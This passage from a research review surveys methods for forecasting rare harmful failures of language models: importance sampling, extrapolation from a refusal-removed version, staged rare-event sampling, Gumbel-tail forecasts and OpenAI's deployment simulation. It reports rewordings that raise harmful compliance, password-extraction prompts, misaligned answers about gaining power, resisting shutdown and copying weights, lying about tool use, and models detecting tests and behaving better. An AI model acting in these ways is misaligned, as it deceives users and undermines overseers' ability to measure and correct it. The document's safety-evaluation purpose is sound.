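Because the estimates take little compute, it was practical to compare 25 plain rewordings of each request. For Phi-4, rewording one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the estimate from about one in a million to 19%. Direct sampling supports the finding that rewording can make harmful answers more likely. Angell and colleagues took 100 requests and drew 100 answers to the original wording of each and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one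 harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. Picking the worst of 25 versions exaggerates the effect of rewording once, although an attacker can pick the worst version too. Some versions also softened the request. For example, one about disputing a credit card charge dropped the user's admission that the dispute was a trick.

The last step was to predict the risk of queries outside the test. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

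1 − F(τ)^n

For example, if 1% of test queries exceed a 10% elicitation probability, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 rewordings and predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. This test was fairly easy because they seem to have split the individual rewordings at random, which would have put versions of nearly every request in both groups.

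The method can miss some failures because it steers the model by weakening refusal. This makes immediate compliance common, but it may do little to make other failures more frequent, such as those where the model refuses at first and gives in several paragraphs later, or those that have nothing to do with refusing. The judge's mistakes also affect the result, since the method estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's answers, rightly or wrongly.

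### Checking estimates at one in a billion

To test importance sampling on much rarer events, Yang and colleagues needed cases where they knew the true rate. They mostly used the chance that a chosen token appears somewhere in a short continuation of "Once upon a time". The model assigns a probability to every token at each step, so even a continuation without the chosen token helps estimate its rate. They summed the chosen token's probabilities at each step until it first appeared, then averaged the sums over many continuations. This gave precise reference rates down to one in a billion.

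Iterative Unalignment retrains the modified model instead of adjusting its internal activity. It rewards the model for getting closer to producing the failure and penalises it for drifting from the original model's token probabilities. If the importance weights become too uneven, the method increases the penalty. It needs no examples of the failure, which is useful because finding them is often the original problem, but it does need a stand-in score to guide training before any failure has occurred.

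The method was tested on 50-token continuations by the small model GPT-2. For events with rates between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, it needed about 1,100 samples to put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true rate. Direct sampling would have needed about 92 million samples. Even including training, the method used roughly 950 times less computation than direct sampling. The savings were generally smaller on the larger Gemma-2 model.

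More complex events were harder to measure. When a continuation had to contain three chosen words in any order, the method reduced total computation only elevenfold for the rarest combination, and it used more computation than direct sampling would have for the four more common ones. Accuracy within a factor of ten is also a loose standard, because an estimate of one in 100 million would leave the true rate anywhere between one in 10 million and one in a billion.

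The stand-in score determines which failures the method can find. To estimate how often an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest training the model towards issuing the delete command. Many of the resulting attempts would lack the permissions and count as harmless, which wastes samples but doesn't distort the estimate. If the score recognised only one of several delete commands the agent might use, the others could stay rare and the estimate would probably be too low.

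### Extrapolating from a less safe version

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, use a modified model without weighting its answers. Their method, logit path extrapolation, starts with the small model Qwen 3 4B and an unsafe version of it with the refusal direction removed. It blends the two models' scores at each token according to a setting α, where 0 gives the unsafe version and 1 gives the original.

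As α rises, the blended model complies with a harmful request less often, and once the compliance rate is below about 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line. Suppose the model complies 32% of the time at α = 0.5, 10% at 0.6, 3.2% at 0.7 and 1% at 0.8. Each step of 0.1 divides the rate by about 3.2, so the tester can extend the line to α = 1 and estimate that the original model complies 0.1% of the time, or one time in 1,000, without having seen it fail.

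Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on HarmBench requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. Some of these requests produced at least one compliant answer in 100,000 attempts, and the others produced none. The method separated the two groups as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many answers.

That result measures only how well the estimates rank requests. The score is the chance that a request from the first group gets a higher estimate than one from the second, so it would be the same if every estimate were 100 times too high. The reported advantage over importance sampling also calls for caution, because the comparison used answers drawn directly from the version without refusals and left out the blending, switching and choice of settings that Angell and colleagues use to keep the weights stable.

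The straight line has been observed, but no theory explains it yet. With 100 answers at each setting, a tester can measure rates from about 50% down to 1%. Estimating a rate of one in a million means extending the line through a further 10,000-fold drop. If the slope is 10% too shallow, the estimate will be nearly four times too high.

The estimate could entirely miss a failure with a separate cause. Suppose the line predicts a rate of one in 10 million, but an unrelated fault also makes the model comply once in 100,000 answers at every setting. The much higher rates used to draw the line would hide that fault, and the estimate would be about 100 times too low.

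### Approaching a failure in stages

When a failure has degrees of severity, a tester can estimate its probability in stages. The chance of an extreme failure equals the chance of a milder one, times the chance of a worse one given that the milder one has happened, and so on up to the extreme one. Each of these chances can be large enough to measure with a modest sample.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use this approach in a method called RareTrap. They looked for prompts that make a model write at enormous length, which wastes computing power. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, they began with 1,000 random prompts, and the longest tenth of the answers exceeded 878 tokens. They then made small changes to the prompts behind those answers, keeping only changes whose answers still exceeded 878 tokens.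 A tenth of the new set exceeded 1,719 tokens. Another round took the threshold to 8,118, and in the final set 33.5% of answers reached 20,000. The estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 queries, which would have produced only about one such answer by direct sampling.

RareTrap needs only the model's answers, so an outsider can use it on a commercial model, but the probability it produces is hard to interpret. Each prompt starts as 200 random numbers, which the program converts into a string of 40 tokens using a helper model's vocabulary. Most of these strings are unlike anything a person would type. The choice of helper also greatly affects the result. Answers from Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B reached 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts made with its own vocabulary, compared with 0.93% of prompts made with a small Qwen model's. Eshra and colleagues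 therefore present the figures as a common standard for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the problem occurs in use.

They checked RareTrap against direct sampling in four cases and found close agreement, but they don't claim that it is accurate at much lower probabilities. The theory also assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The commercial models don't meet this assumption because they ran with their usual random sampling.

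*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general framework borrowed from the physics of rare molecular events. A tester chooses a score for the behaviour of interest, biases the sampling towards extreme scores, and then reweights the results to recover the original probabilities. To bias the sampling, a program cuts an existing answer at a random point, lets the model rewrite the rest, and is more likely to accept the change if the score moves in the wanted direction, with the bias increasing in steps.

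One demonstration estimated how often a tiny model trained on children's stories would write text that is very hard to read. The biased runs generated about as many tokens as 4.2 million direct samples but reached far rarer text. Doubling the length of the runs changed some of the estimates for the rarest text by nearly 100%, so those estimates are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. The runs also produced examples of the failures, many of which were one syllable repeated dozens of times. The model assigned this repetition a fairly high probability, even though no children's story contains it.

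Staged methods work only when a failure can be approached gradually. They suit a failure such as excessive length, because an answer can be somewhat too long. But an agent either deletes a database or doesn't, and there may be no score that shows it getting close. Small changes to an answer may also never lead to a completely different way of failing. Yang and colleagues tested the method of Dorman and colleagues on their own single-token events, giving it somewhat more computation than their own method used. The Dorman method found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

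### Answers, prompts and access

The methods differ in what a tester must have and in what their probabilities describe, so their results are not interchangeable.

| Method | What the tester needs | Probability estimated | Rates checked against a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | The model's weights and a formula for generating prompts | Over random prompts, with one fixed answer to each | Down to one in a billion, for single tokens |
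| Angell and colleagues | The model's weights | Over answers to one prompt | Down to about one in 10,000 |
| Yang and colleagues | The model's weights and a score that can guide training | Over answers to one prompt | Down to one in a billion, mostly for single tokens |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Token scores from the model and a less safe version | Over answers to one prompt | Ranking of prompts only |
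| Dorman and colleagues | A way to have the model continue a partly written answer, and a graded score | Over answers to one prompt | Only rates that 4.2 million direct samples could show |
| Eshra and colleagues | Answers and a graded score | Over artificial prompts | Four cases where direct sampling was practical |

An estimate of a product's per-query failure rate must account for variation in both prompts and answers. A developer can draw prompts from real use, estimate the elicitation probability of each and take the average. Deployment simulation, which replays past conversations with a new model, can supply these prompts.

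A test with too few prompts can miss rare failures even if it measures each prompt's failure rate precisely. Suppose all of a model's failures come from one prompt in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 real prompts then has a 90% chance of containing none of the dangerous ones, in which case the estimated failure rate will be close to zero however well the method works. The rule of three applies to prompts as well as answers, so even if all 1,000 sampled prompts are safe, up to 0.3% of all prompts could still be dangerous. To estimate the risk from prompts outside the sample, a tester has to assume something about how risk varies across prompts, as forecasts based on extreme value theory do.

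## Can a small test forecast the worst failures of a large deployment?

Jones and colleagues assume that risk follows a regular pattern among the most dangerous queries in a test, and that the pattern continues among the more dangerous queries found only in a larger sample. A developer could then test 1,000 queries, see no failures, and still estimate how dangerous the worst query in a million will be. SABER predicts what happens when an attacker repeats the same requests more times, whereas this method predicts the risk of untested queries.

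### Three measures of risk

Suppose a deployed model will receive n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Jones and colleagues measure the risk in three ways:

- Worst-query risk is the highest of these probabilities, max(p₁, …, pₙ). It describes the single most effective query, such as the best of n jailbreaks.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries in the population whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold τ, or P(p > τ). With τ at 0.5, it counts only queries that produce the behaviour more often than not.
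- Aggregate risk, as before, is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once.

Aggregate risk and worst-query risk can differ widely. If each of 10,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, the aggregate risk is 63%, but the worst-query risk is only 0.01%, and no query comes near a 50% threshold. If instead one query has a probability of 63% and the other 9,999 have zero, both risks are 63%.

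To forecast all three, Jones and colleagues estimate Q(n), the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. For example, the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least Q(100). The forecast of worst-query risk is Q(n). Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that the worst of n queries exceeds Q(n) about 63% of the time, so the forecast is a typical value rather than an upper limit. The behaviour frequency is 1/n′, where n′ is the number of queries at which Q(n′) equals τ. For aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues use a program to draw n elicitation probabilities at random, using the test results for ordinary queries and the forecast for queries more dangerous than any in the test.

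### Why the highest scores might lie on a straight line

The method converts each elicitation probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

where log is the natural logarithm. A probability of 10⁻⁶ has a score of −2.63, 10⁻⁴ has −2.22 and 0.5 has 0.37. The score can be any number, however large or small, so a forecast made on this scale always converts back to a valid probability.

Extreme value theory describes how the largest values in a sample behave as the sample grows. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample, suitably rescaled, approaches one of three types of distribution. In one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the probability that the maximum is at most x is e^(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)), where μ sets the location and β the spread. For large x, the chance of exceeding x is then about e^(−(x−μ)/β), so the logarithm of that chance falls roughly linearly with x.

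Jones and colleagues assume that the scores have a tail like this. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, then for high scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

with a negative. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n reaches:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

(The original paper's formula has a minus sign before b, which seems to be a mistake.) Every tenfold increase in n therefore adds the same amount to the score, and so divides −log Q(n) by the same factor. This is a power law, but it relates different quantities from the power law for repeated attacks.

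To find a and b, the developer ranks the m test queries by score and takes the ten highest. The share of queries at or above the i-th highest score is about i/m. The developer then uses ordinary least squares to fit a line to the ten pairs of score and log(i/m), and extends the line to the size of the deployment.

An analogy with training suggests a Gumbel tail. When developers train a language model with more computation, the logarithm of its average loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computation. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct text. Searching more queries for a high p is also a kind of optimisation, so log(−log p) might fall in the same way as the number of queries, n, grows. This analogy makes a Gumbel tail plausible, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

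A Gumbel limit for the maximum doesn't quite justify extrapolating along a straight line, either. Schwarzer and Niekum note that the maximum of normally distributed values approaches a Gumbel distribution, yet the logarithm of a normal distribution's tail curves downward, roughly as −x²/2. A short stretch of that curve looks straight, but a line fitted to it and extended far beyond would give forecasts that are too high.

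### A worked forecast

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and finds that the top 1% begins at an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% at 10⁻⁴. The ten highest scores span this range, so for simplicity we can draw the line through its two ends. −log p is 13.8 at 10⁻⁶ and 9.2 at 10⁻⁴, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by about two thirds. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase will do the same, which gives 6.14 for 10,000 queries, 4.09 for 100,000 and 2.73 for one million. To convert these values back to probabilities, we compute e^(−6.14), which is about 0.002, and so on.

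The aggregate risk in the table assumes that the line holds throughout the top 1% and that the other 99% of queries never fail.

| Queries in deployment | Forecast worst-query risk | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | 12% |
| 1 million | 0.065 | 73% |
| 10 million | 0.16 | practically 100% |
| 1 billion | 0.45 | practically 100% |

Over a million queries, the model will probably fail at least once, even though the query most likely to cause a failure will probably do so only about one time in 15. Jones and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments, where aggregate risk could be high even though no single query was likely to cause a failure.

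The line also gives the behaviour frequency. About one query in 2.6 million has an elicitation probability above 10%, and about one in 2.4 billion has a probability above 50%. These frequencies are very sensitive to the slope. If the top 0.1% had begun at 2 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast worst-query risk for a million queries would have doubled to 0.14, but the frequency above 50% would have risen about 16-fold, to one in 150 million. If it had begun at 5 × 10⁻⁵, that frequency would have fallen to one in 97 billion.

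Chance alone can cause errors of this size. Even if the line described the population perfectly, the highest elicitation probability in a test of 1,000 queries would fall between about 0.000014 and 0.004 in 90% of tests. Using ten scores reduces the effect of one unusual query but doesn't remove it. The deployment varies too, so even with a perfect forecast of 0.002 for 10,000 queries, the true worst-query risk would be more than ten times higher or lower about 7% of the time.

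### Forecasting dangerous answers

For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues wrote 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained to be helpful without refusing, write 100,000 queries per question meant to draw out the answer. They removed any query that contained the answer's key word, then divided the rest into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, so they could check each forecast against the measured result. They ran the experiment on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, which had not yet been trained as assistants.

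They compared the Gumbel-tail method with a simpler baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the test scores instead of fitting a line to the highest ten. They call it log-normal because it makes −log p log-normal. (Biroli's log-normal tail is a different assumption, about the success rate itself.)

The Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, while the baseline forecasts were too low in 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model. According to the paper's introduction, 86% of misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

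The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, which is much larger than these percentages suggest. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses averaged under two percentage points. Larger tests reduced the average error from a factor of about 105 with 100 test queries to about 22 with 1,000, while the baseline hardly improved.

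Jones and colleagues also forecast the other two measures and ran a separate experiment on misaligned choices. The next table converts their average logarithmic errors to factors, so 6 means a typical forecast was six times too high or too low.

| What they forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers: worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Dangerous answers: behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
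| Dangerous answers: aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 11 | 12,500 |

For behaviour frequency, the researchers made forecasts only when fewer than one test query in m exceeded the threshold, which is when a developer would need a forecast. As in the worked example, a small error in the slope becomes a very large error in the frequency, which probably explains the baseline's huge errors here. For aggregate risk, they simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries. They had only 100,000 queries per question, so they reused some, which they say made the measured risk slightly too low.

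### Forecasting misaligned choices

A company that builds a product on a language model usually gives it a system prompt, which contains standing instructions about its role and tone. Some system prompts could make the model more likely to misbehave, and the model's developer can't test every one that customers will write. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for jobs such as sales and medicine and combined them with 107 multiple-choice questions. Each question had one misaligned answer, such as gaining power, resisting shutdown or copying the model's own weights elsewhere. Here the elicitation probability is the chance that Claude 3.5 Sonnet picks the misaligned answer under a given system prompt.

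The worst-query forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Some questions were easy to forecast because they already produced a high probability of the misaligned answer in the small sample. On questions where no test prompt had pushed that probability above 0.5, the error was 0.14, not far below the baseline's 0.18. The two methods did about equally well when the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one measure. Fitting the tail had the clearest advantage for behaviour frequency.

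A model's multiple-choice answers may also be weak evidence of what it would do as an agent with real tools, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge.

### Choosing which model should write the attacks

Forecasts can also help a tester decide how to spend a limited budget. Suppose a cheap model can write 50,000 attacking queries for the price of 5,000 from a better one. The better model's queries may be more dangerous on average, but the cheap model has ten times as many chances to produce an exceptionally dangerous one. Jones and colleagues applied the forecasting method to 100 to 1,000 queries from each of two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to predict which would find the more dangerous query.

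Across 223 combinations of budget, price and test size, the prediction was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common winner. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two worst-query risks differed by more than a factor of 100, which were the cases where the choice mattered most. That is useful for deciding where to spend money, but the prediction was still wrong in about one in five of those cases.

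### One sentence in place of every harmful answer

Most of the misuse results measure the probability that the model would write one particular sentence chosen in advance, or one key word within it, rather than how often the model gave dangerous instructions. Researchers can calculate this probability in a single pass through the model, without generating an answer. But the same information can be worded in many other ways, so the probability of one sentence may be far below the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues criticise this choice and suggest that importance sampling could supply better elicitation probabilities. Parulekar and Liu propose using their own estimates for the same purpose.

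In a smaller check, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about three when assuming that the deployment would be no worse than the test. When the worst-query risk was below 0.5 in the test but above it in deployment, the method forecast a value above 0.5 in 75% of cases.

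This supports using the line for answers in general, but over a narrower range. The simulated deployments had at most 10,000 queries, and 100 answers can't measure a probability much below 1%, so the failures were fairly common. Checking for a key word is also a crude way to judge answers, because it counts a refusal that mentions the word as a failure and misses correct instructions that avoid it.

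In their experiment on unseen rewordings, Angell and colleagues used estimates of actual harmfulness but didn't test the Gumbel line. Their approach can't predict anything worse than the worst query already in the test, so it suits a deployment about twice the size of the test, like theirs, but not one a thousand times larger. Eshra and colleagues avoid extrapolation, but only for artificial prompts.

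### From thousands of queries to billions

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the tests. Going from 1,000 queries to one day of ChatGPT use is a three-million-fold increase, more than twice as far on a logarithmic scale. They argue that this takes only slightly more extrapolation, and in their plain-language summary they describe calculating risks for millions of queries from a few thousand. But nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far, and producing a billion queries to find out would cost too much.

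The forecasts also rely on test and deployment queries coming from the same distribution. Real attackers may adapt, unlike those in the experiments. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that a difference between the two distributions that is small by standard statistical measures can still produce an arbitrarily large forecasting error in a big enough deployment. Changing one query in a million barely alters the overall distribution, but it can determine the worst query in a deployment of ten million.

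In one experiment, a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, was given a secret password and told never to reveal it, and each prompt tried to extract it. When the test and deployment prompts came from the same mixture, forecasts of the highest leak probability were typically off by about 1.8 orders of magnitude. When the test contained only the mildest type of prompt and the deployment contained the other types, the error grew to about 3.7 orders of magnitude, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

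A developer can allow for the difference between test and deployment queries if they can put a limit on it. Schwarzer and Niekum show that if queries at every high level of risk are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test, forecasting for ten times as many queries compensates for the difference. In the worked example, that would raise the worst-query forecast for a million queries from 0.065 to 0.16. The forecast could still be too low for other reasons. An adaptive attacker may also make dangerous queries far more than ten times as common.

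### Why forecasts tend to come out too high

Schwarzer and Niekum split the error in a Gumbel-tail forecast into parts with different causes. One part comes from the fitting procedure and appears even when the tail is perfectly straight. With ten scores and a deployment ten times the size of the test, this part inflates the forecast, on average, by as much as multiplying the number of deployment queries by about 2.2 would. In the worked example, the forecast would be about 0.005 when the worst-query risk is 0.002.

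Some of this probably comes from how the method uses its fitted line. It fits the logarithm of the survival share against the score, then inverts the equation to predict the score. When the points are scattered, the inverted line always rises at least as steeply with log n as a line fitted directly to predict the score, so the scatter pushes long forecasts upwards. The bias stays positive for almost any practical choice of sizes, but it becomes negative if the developer fits many more scores, about 80 for a tenfold extrapolation.

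The abstract of *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* describes this bias as favourable to safety. The bias also fits the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were too high about twice as often as too low. But developers shouldn't treat it as a safety margin, because it is an average over many possible tests and they usually have the results of only one.

The tail's shape adds another error. If risk rises more slowly among the most dangerous queries than the line implies, the forecast will be even higher than it would be from the fitting bias alone. If risk rises faster, this error either offsets part of the fitting bias or outweighs it and makes the forecast too low.

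### When the test misses a whole type of failure

The most dangerous underestimates occur when a rare type of query is much riskier than the rest. Suppose that one query in 100,000 uses an unusual encoding that nearly always gets past the model's safety training. A deployment of a million queries will contain about ten of these, but a test of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none. The line may then fit the test's ten highest scores perfectly without accounting for the encoding.

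No method of fitting the line can fix this, because the test contains no information about the rare type. The fitting bias helps a little, but it is far too small to correct a forecast that is thousands of times too low. A larger test or a deliberate search for unusual attacks can help by finding the rare type, but neither is guaranteed to do so.

Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on real prompts, which is the closest thing so far to an independent replication. They used 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with a word from a list of offensive terms. They tested 11 open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They didn't repeat the dangerous-substance experiment because that would have meant releasing material that could help people cause harm.

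For every model, the typical forecast was too low for at least some deployment sizes. At the size where the forecast fell furthest short, the true worst-query risk was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. The tests contained only 44 prompts, so the ten highest scores made up almost a quarter of each test, too large a share to represent the extreme tail. Jones and colleagues used tests at least twice as large.

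A bigger test doesn't necessarily make the forecast accurate. In a related experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast a similar measure of offensive openings for Qwen3-0.6B, always for a deployment ten times as large as the test. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. With 5,000 prompts, forecasts of answer length and of toxicity scores from a separate program were also too high on average.

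They suggest that some of these measures have a ceiling. A line fitted below the ceiling continues past it, while the real values level off. The same could happen with elicitation probabilities if a safeguard kept the probability for every query below, say, 10%. The direction of the error can therefore depend on the behaviour and the size of the test. A developer can't assume that a forecast for a new behaviour will be too high just because most earlier ones were.

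### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast more accurate. During training, a program repeatedly divides a large set of queries into a small test and a larger mock deployment. It fits the line to the test, predicts the highest scores in the deployment, and adjusts the model to reduce the squared errors in those predictions. Schwarzer and Niekum call this error the forecastability loss.

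Training can make a model's failures easier to forecast by making them more likely. In one version of the password game, the forecasting error fell by almost 90%, but the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore blocks any adjustment aimed at raising a query's risk. For example, if the forecast is too low for a dangerous query, training can lower that query's risk but can't raise the risk of the test queries to make the line steeper.

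With this restriction, training for predictability reduced the squared forecasting error in the password game by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to keep the password secret reduced the error by a factor of less than six. Both kinds of training greatly reduced the highest leak probability. In a second experiment, an agent moved through a grid that sometimes contained traps. There, training for predictability improved the forecasts about as much as ordinary training for good performance did.

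An early attempt on the toxic WildChat prompts made the forecasts more accurate and almost eliminated the offensive openings, but the models stopped giving usable answers. Most of the replies the researchers examined consisted of asterisks. The safeguard against changing the model too much had checked the wrong part of the reply. A version designed to change the model as little as possible kept almost all the replies to ordinary prompts normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

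The asterisks show why a developer needs other measurements after training on a risk score. In the password game, the score covered only the first token of the reply, so a model could have improved its score by revealing the password a few words later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. Of these, 388 revealed the password before training, and none did after.

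The researchers tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, mostly on artificial tasks with failures they had planted. Training also requires risk scores for query sets as large as the deployments it prepares the model for. A developer who could score a billion queries would have little need to forecast the worst of them, so the method is most useful when one expensive round of training can improve many later forecasts from small tests.

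## What do the records of deployed systems show?

The accuracy of a failure forecast depends on how closely the test queries match those in real use. OpenAI gets a close match by taking its test queries from past ChatGPT conversations, a method it calls deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with the failure rates that OpenAI measured after release.

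### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They cut off each conversation after the sampled message and have the unreleased model write the next answer. GPT-5 Thinking then checks these answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share it flags in each category is the forecast for that category. After release, GPT-5 Thinking also checks real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the rates it finds with the forecasts.

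Eleven of the categories cover breaches of OpenAI's content and safety rules, such as helping with violent crime. The other nine mostly cover dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished work. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and the rest with three earlier models in the series. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason at length before answering.

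GPT-5.4's most common fault was presenting something as true when its own reasoning indicated otherwise. The judge found this in 322 of every 100,000 answers, and unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000. If no answer had more than one fault, the judge flagged about one answer in 70 across all categories. Even the rarest category was many times more common than one in a million, so ordinary sampling could measure it.

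### How the forecasts for GPT-5.4 turned out

Williams and colleagues first filed their forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

The table gives some of the results, in flagged answers per 100,000. For the forecasts, GPT-5.4 answered messages that users had sent to GPT-5.2.

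| Misbehaviour | Measured for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts for the series. The forecast for help with violent wrongdoing matched the measured rate, and the forecast for lying about tools was within 5% of the measured rate, which had more than tripled. The simulation did worst on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. That forecast was 21 times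 too low, equivalent to predicting 12 cases in 700,000 answers when the measured rate would give about 250. Reusing GPT-5.2's rate would have come closer.

Some decisions only require knowing whether a fault will become more or less common. OpenAI's older method of predicting this uses "challenging prompts", real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover nine categories of forbidden content. Over three releases, the rate for a category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts in seven.

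The simulation wrongly predicted the direction of change only once, when it forecast a fall in sexual content from GPT-5.2 and the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000. The challenging prompts elicited no extremist content from any of the four models, so they did not predict the rise in its rate in real use from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.4.

Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind GPT-5.4 forecasts, because the researchers simulated the earlier releases in retrospect. The 13 also leave out small changes, and a developer can't know beforehand which changes will be small. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

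Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Some faults are always far more common than others, so even a crude forecast can correlate well with the measured rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change since GPT-5.2.

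Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate than that simple assumption, but it was no better overall on their main score, which measures how improbable each forecast makes the observed counts. It did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine steadier ones. The simulation therefore helps most when a fault is about to become much more or less common. However, OpenAI acknowledges that occasional large errors make it hard to know whether a predicted jump is real or comes from the simulation.

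### Why some forecasts missed

Results from replayed conversations may differ from those in real use because users send a new model different messages, or because the simulated setting differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. The model and messages were then the same as in real use, so any gap beyond chance had to come from the setting.

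Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation differed from the product. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated answers and the software that serves users. They have since addressed this difference.

Failure rates also change while the model stays the same. In many categories, the rate varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than it changed when the next model replaced it. Changes in the system prompt and in what people ask may both contribute. A per-query failure rate for a real product is therefore an average over a period, and recent conversations are probably a better basis for a forecast than older ones.

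A change in measurement can make past forecasts impossible to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company had changed its simulation so much since the previous release that it could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with the outcomes. The card forecasts 8.6 harassing answers per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, whereas Williams and colleagues measured 63.4 for GPT-5.4. Because the method changed, these figures don't establish a sevenfold improvement.

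### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

Models sometimes detect a safety test, and they may then behave better than they would with real users. Replayed conversations contain fewer clues that they are tests. Williams and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests. The copies labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. They labelled between 98.9% and 100% of conventional tests correctly, mostly because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

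The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, compared with 26.8% of runs in a set of tests for scheming. This is good evidence that the model treated the simulation much like real use, at least in chat.

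The evidence for newer models doing agentic work is weaker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on coding tasks in which Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% in the original runs. Several models produced the original runs, so part of the gap may reflect Astra's tendencies. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on the same simulated tasks was 2.8%.

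### What outsiders can check

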